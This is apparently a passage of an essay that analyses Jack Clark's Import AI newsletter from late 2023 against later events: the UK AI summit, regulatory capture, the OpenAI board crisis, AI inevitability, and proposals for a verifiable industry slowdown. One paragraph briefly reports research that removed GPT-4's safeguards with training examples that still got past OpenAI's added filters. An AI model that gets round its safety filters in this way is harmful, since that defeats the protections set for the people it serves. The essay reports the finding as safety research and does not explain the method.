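Clark's July essay makes this harder to read as simple lobbying, because in it he predicted that companies would capture governments and asked for stronger public institutions to prevent it. In issue 347 he described only governments reaching for control, days after a summit where critics complained of the opposite. Both descriptions can be true, since companies may well lobby the same officials who are trying to control them. The Open Markets Institute's *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, a summary of a newspaper article by its Europe director and others, accused Sunak of favouring big technology companies over civil society. Peta Masters,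 a computer scientist, worried in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. Clark's description of his own industry's products as "hard political power" does not ease that worry. Even Martin, who liked the summit, listed capture by the existing giants as one of its three unsolved problems.

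Anthropic answered part of this by arguing that independent tests would help smaller developers, because they could compete with large ones on the same safety evaluations. That seems right for tests that a government pays for and runs. But large companies can absorb the cost and delay of licences and audits during training more easily than small ones can. Whether regulation protects incumbent AI companies therefore depends a lot on which of the academics' demands a government adopts, and Clark's note did not distinguish between them.

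### Did governments choose to fall behind?

Clark was right that very few organizations could build frontier models. In 2023 the AI Council, a panel that advised the British government, also said that few companies could build them because they required so many resources. It warned that the state would face a widening technology gap unless it built up national capability.

It is less clear that governments had chosen this. Only a week earlier, Clark had praised the plan for a British supercomputer, and the US order had just launched a pilot of a similar American scheme. He mentions neither in the note. Both efforts were late and modest, so he could still have argued that governments had neglected the field for years, but he wrote as if they were still refusing to start.

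Money alone doesn't explain the gap either. Clark later estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOPs would cost about $104 million, so the price of the British supercomputer would have paid for roughly ten. A government would also have needed people who knew how to train such models. In July Clark had advised the taskforce not to try, because training was expensive and the methods were barely documented. He had also told it to rent commercial computers for its tests, since government machines came with slow and poor software. His advice was for a small testing team, not national research, but it suggests that buying hardware would not have been enough.

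The weakest part of the claim is that more developers would make policy simpler. No single company would have such an advantage in knowledge, and governments could learn about frontier models from universities or their own staff, but governments would also have more developers to watch. Two weeks later, in his item on DiLoCo, Clark treated the spread of training to more places as a threat to governing AI. He never reconciled the two positions in these issues. A policy that reduces the concentration of power can easily make rules harder to enforce.

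### The summits and the institute since 2023

The summit series moved away from safety. After a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, France held the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the British defence think tank RUSI described a turn to "boosterism" and deep fractures between governments. The US and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, as Computing's *IT Essentials* reported. India hosted the next summit in February 2026, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Geneva would host the 2027 summit. The Swiss president wants that meeting to focus on international law, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

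The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, did better. By 2026 it had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute's testers found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them. In April 2026, a year after the period covered by the British risk assessment ended, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking ability. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the US to get access, and that it published its findings within six days. The institute closely resembles the technical team Clark sketched in July 2023, and CEPA quotes him calling third-party testing "a really important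 part of the AI ecosystem".

But the institute still has no legal power to make companies submit their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. The explanation, quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Trump administration reversed its request in October. The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

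Clark's theory of incumbents fits 2026 much better than it fitted the summit. By July, the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The administration also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In issue 347, though, Clark wrote about governments and companies as two sides, and did not foresee that one government would use its power over the companies to limit what an allied government could see.

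## The OpenAI board crisis and the essay on inevitability

At Bletchley Park, governments settled for voluntary cooperation from the AI companies. About two weeks later, OpenAI's directors tried to use a much stronger power over their own company. Their nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business and could dismiss its chief executive without asking the investors, and even Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote.

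### From 17 to 22 November 2023

- **17 November:** Four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.
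- **19 November:** Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.
- **20 November:** Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.
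- **21–22 November:** Late in the evening in California, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, would chair it, alongside the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay.

The law firm WilmerHale then investigated. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. It found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not made it necessary. But Toner said on a podcast two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, since directors can lose trust in what a chief executive tells them about safety without thinking that any particular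 product is dangerous.

Sutskever gave more detail in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of habitual lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Murati.

Sutskever also said that over the weekend after the dismissal, the directors and the leaders of Anthropic, Clark's company, discussed merging the two companies and putting Anthropic's leadership in charge. He did not know which side had approached the other. He disliked the idea, but other directors were more open to it. The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Reporters had written in November 2023 that the board approached Dario Amodei and that he declined.

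### What Import AI printed instead

Issue 349 came out on 20 November, the day of the staff letter. Clark led with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead. It predicts the weather six hours ahead from current conditions and those six hours earlier, then uses each prediction to make the next. It has only 36.7 million parameters, and Clark called it a reminder that useful AI need not consume enormous resources.

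Clark came closest to the week's main story in his item on removing GPT-4's safeguards. The researchers had warned OpenAI before publishing, and the company had added filters that caught some of the harmful prompts, but the researchers' training examples still got through. He described this unsolved safety problem at OpenAI on a day when most of its staff were threatening to leave, and he wrote nothing about who was running the company.

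A week later he led with PANDA, a system that finds pancreatic cancer in ordinary CT scans. Chinese researchers had trained it on scans of 3,208 patients. In a test on 20,530 others, it detected 92.9% of the lesions and correctly cleared 99.9% of the people without one. Clark called it the kind of AI that "everyone wants, no one hates, and politicians can believe in", and contrasted it with a "vast and inscrutable alien mind". The comparison makes sense as a comment on the paper, though it may also reflect some weariness with OpenAI.

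His item on Kyutai, the French laboratory, was a more natural place to discuss the crisis. He presented open European laboratories as a response to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and wondered whether they would offer a really different vision. He left out a good argument for not depending on one closed supplier, which is that OpenAI had just come close to losing nearly all its staff.

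### Why the newsletter was silent

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the crisis fell outside the newsletter's scope. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) called the newsletter his main hobby outside work, a routine of reading and summarizing research papers. A boardroom fight doesn't fit that routine. But he wrote this two and a half years after the crisis, and in November 2023 he was making exceptions for new laboratories and funding rounds. The newsletter's scope therefore explains the lack of a news item better than the lack of even a passing mention.

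Lead time explains very little of his silence, since it continued in later issues. He recalled in issue 458 that he had a baby at home that November, but he still published every week, so he doesn't seem to have been too busy.

His ties to both companies are a plausible reason for not covering the dismissal, though no statement of his confirms it. The merger talks make it more plausible, because if he knew about them, almost anything he wrote about OpenAI's leadership could have drawn on confidential discussions or appeared to. But in the middle of the crisis he still printed an unflattering result about OpenAI's safeguards from a research paper, which suggests that the newsletter's remit mattered at least as much as his ties. Most likely, the dismissal fell outside what he usually covered, and his position gave him a good reason not to make an exception. He may also have commented on it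 outside the newsletter.

### The essay in issue 351

On 3 December, eleven days after the crisis ended, Clark opened the newsletter with an essay on whether anyone can change the course of AI. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People near the centre of a fast-moving field feel that they have power over it. This feeling is an illusion "99.9% of the time".
2. Too many people are working on AI, and it is too useful, for any individual to carry out a "pivotal act". AI safety writers use this term for one decisive intervention that changes how the technology turns out, such as stopping everyone else from building a dangerous system.
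3. AI is "overdetermined", meaning that it has more than enough causes, so taking one away would not prevent it. If money and computing power keep flowing in for long enough, nearly everything the technology makes possible will happen.
4. An individual can still bring some capabilities forward by putting resources into them, describe clearly what is coming, do both together, or refuse to take part. Clark thought that refusing felt a little like not voting, which is itself a kind of vote. He invited readers to email him other options.

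None of this excused anybody, in his view, because no one in the field is a moral bystander.

He then predicted that the politics of AI would come to matter more than its technical details. He gave two examples of this happening with earlier technologies. The politics of mass production overtook Taylorism, a set of methods for managing factory work. The shipping container made transport far more efficient, but people now associate it with the politics of globalization. He thought AI might similarly strengthen existing technology companies or censors, or make possible new forces such as "hyper-efficient despotism". He wrote that he would rather work on something less political. He reached no firm conclusion and said he was publishing the essay partly to register his confusion.

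### Was it about OpenAI?

The timing supports this reading, as does Clark's remark that "broader events in the field" had helped prompt the essay. The first step also fits OpenAI's directors fairly well, since they were very close to the centre and had the formal power to act, but lost within five days.

But the executive order and the summit were broader events too, and he named the order in the next item. He also connected the essay to an earlier one about confusion in AI, published in issue 337 before any of the month's three events. His historical examples cover whole industries over decades, and a pivotal act usually means something much larger than dismissing a chief executive. The crisis may well have sharpened his thinking or prompted him to write it down when he did, but the argument would read almost the same without it.

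### Testing the argument

The crisis illustrates what Clark meant by "overdetermined". The board removed the head of the leading AI company, and within three days Microsoft was ready to take in Altman, Brockman and potentially most of the staff. If the directors had refused to back down, much of the same work would probably have continued at Microsoft.

The crisis is a poor test of whether anyone can slow AI down, however, because WilmerHale found that the directors were not trying to. They also gave staff and investors hardly any explanation, so they may have lost because they were badly prepared. The staff letter is evidence against the broader view that people have little influence over events. Hundreds of employees acted together, made a credible threat and reversed the decision within days. They did so to support one person, which suggests that individuals matter too.

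Clark's list includes only things an individual can do. He left out agreements between companies, laws and treaties, which are what people usually mean when they talk about slowing AI. The omission matters because the strongest argument for inevitability depends on developers deciding separately. If ten developers decide separately whether to build some dangerous capability, and each has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With thirty developers it falls to about 4%. A binding agreement would make each developer's choice depend on the others', so this calculation would no longer apply. OpenAI's crisis happened inside one company and has almost no bearing on whether such an agreement could work.

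The third and fourth steps are also in tension. If people can bring a capability forward by spending more on it, they can presumably delay it by spending less. Even if everything possible happens eventually, a ten-year delay could matter enormously, and so could the order in which things arrive.

Clark covered a version of this idea later in the same issue. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wanted people to build defensive technologies first, such as protection against pandemics and disinformation, without racing ahead or banning AI. Buterin had also run nine informal polls on Twitter, and in each one most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by any single group. Polls of one man's followers are weak evidence about the public, but they do suggest that the demand for AI, which Clark took as a reason nobody could stop it, has limits.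 Clark recommended Buterin's post warmly but did not revisit his own essay in light of it.

### From inevitability to a "brake pedal"

In issue 410, in 2025, Clark wrote about "eschatological" AI policy, the work of people who enter policy because they think AI could end the world. He thought they often didn't notice how strange they sounded to officials already dealing with wars and economic trouble. In the terms of his 2023 essay, they were describing what was coming to people who could act on it but weren't listening.

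By May 2026 Clark was openly sympathetic to slowing down. In a lecture at Oxford, which he published in issue 458, he said that slowing the technology "elegantly", if possible, "would likely be a good thing". He thought companies and countries would keep competing unless there was a coordinated global slowdown. He also thought that spending on data centres had already guaranteed some future progress, which is close to what he wrote in 2023.

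Patricia Clarke (2026), in *UK needs to form Cobra committee for AI, says Anthropic co-founder*, interviewed him in Oxford for *The Observer*. He wanted Britain to set up an AI committee like Cobra, which handles national emergencies, and predicted that AI systems would be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028.

This prediction seems to be what gave the question its urgency. In June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro set out the evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products and systems. In a standard test, models had to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Judgement lagged behind. Favaro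 and Clark looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and the best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. (Clark had covered an early and much narrower case in issue 350, in the week after Altman's return: Facebook software that designed better models for predicting clicks than its engineers had.)

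Favaro and Clark repeated the Oxford lecture's remark about slowing down almost word for word, this time as the company's view. They wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would only change who was in front. A meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and prove to one another that they had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what should trigger the pause, what should end it, and who should settle disputes. If all this could be verified, they expected Anthropic to slow down or pause when the others did.

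Clark still doubted what one actor could achieve, but he had added the collective option that was missing in 2023. He put it more simply on the BBC's *Newsnight*, complaining that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, MyJoyOnline reported.

The difficulty of building a brake depends partly on what the companies want. If they would all prefer to slow down together and each only fears stopping alone, proof that the others have stopped should be enough. But if each would prefer to race ahead while the others wait, cheating must also leave a company worse off. Anthropic's promise fits the first situation, while Favaro and Clark described the second when they warned that a company that secretly kept going could end up in the lead.

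Quick detection would narrow the difference, since the other companies could resume training as soon as they caught a cheat. By Anthropic's figures, the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a company that cheated for one month would increase that length by about 19%, and one that went undetected for six months would nearly triple it. Favaro and Clark considered training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. That is surely true of small runs, but the progress of distributed training since DiLoCo is weaker evidence that anyone could hide a frontier run.

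Anthropic's motives are open to question as well. A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of the company until someone builds a way to check compliance. The post also appeared days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), which noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Neither point makes the reasoning about coordination wrong, but both are reasons to judge Anthropic by whether it helps build the checks, as it said it would.

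Others in the industry were moving toward the same position. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter whose backers wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Altman, Amodei and Musk were among the leaders who did so. Three days later, in the interview *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026), Clark used that phrase to describe the difficulty: everyone might be better off going slower, but each company has reasons not to go first.

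Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that any of the companies could in theory slow down at any time. They listed the main obstacles to slowing down together as competition at home and with China, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. OpenAI had at least put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic was still moving toward a public listing.
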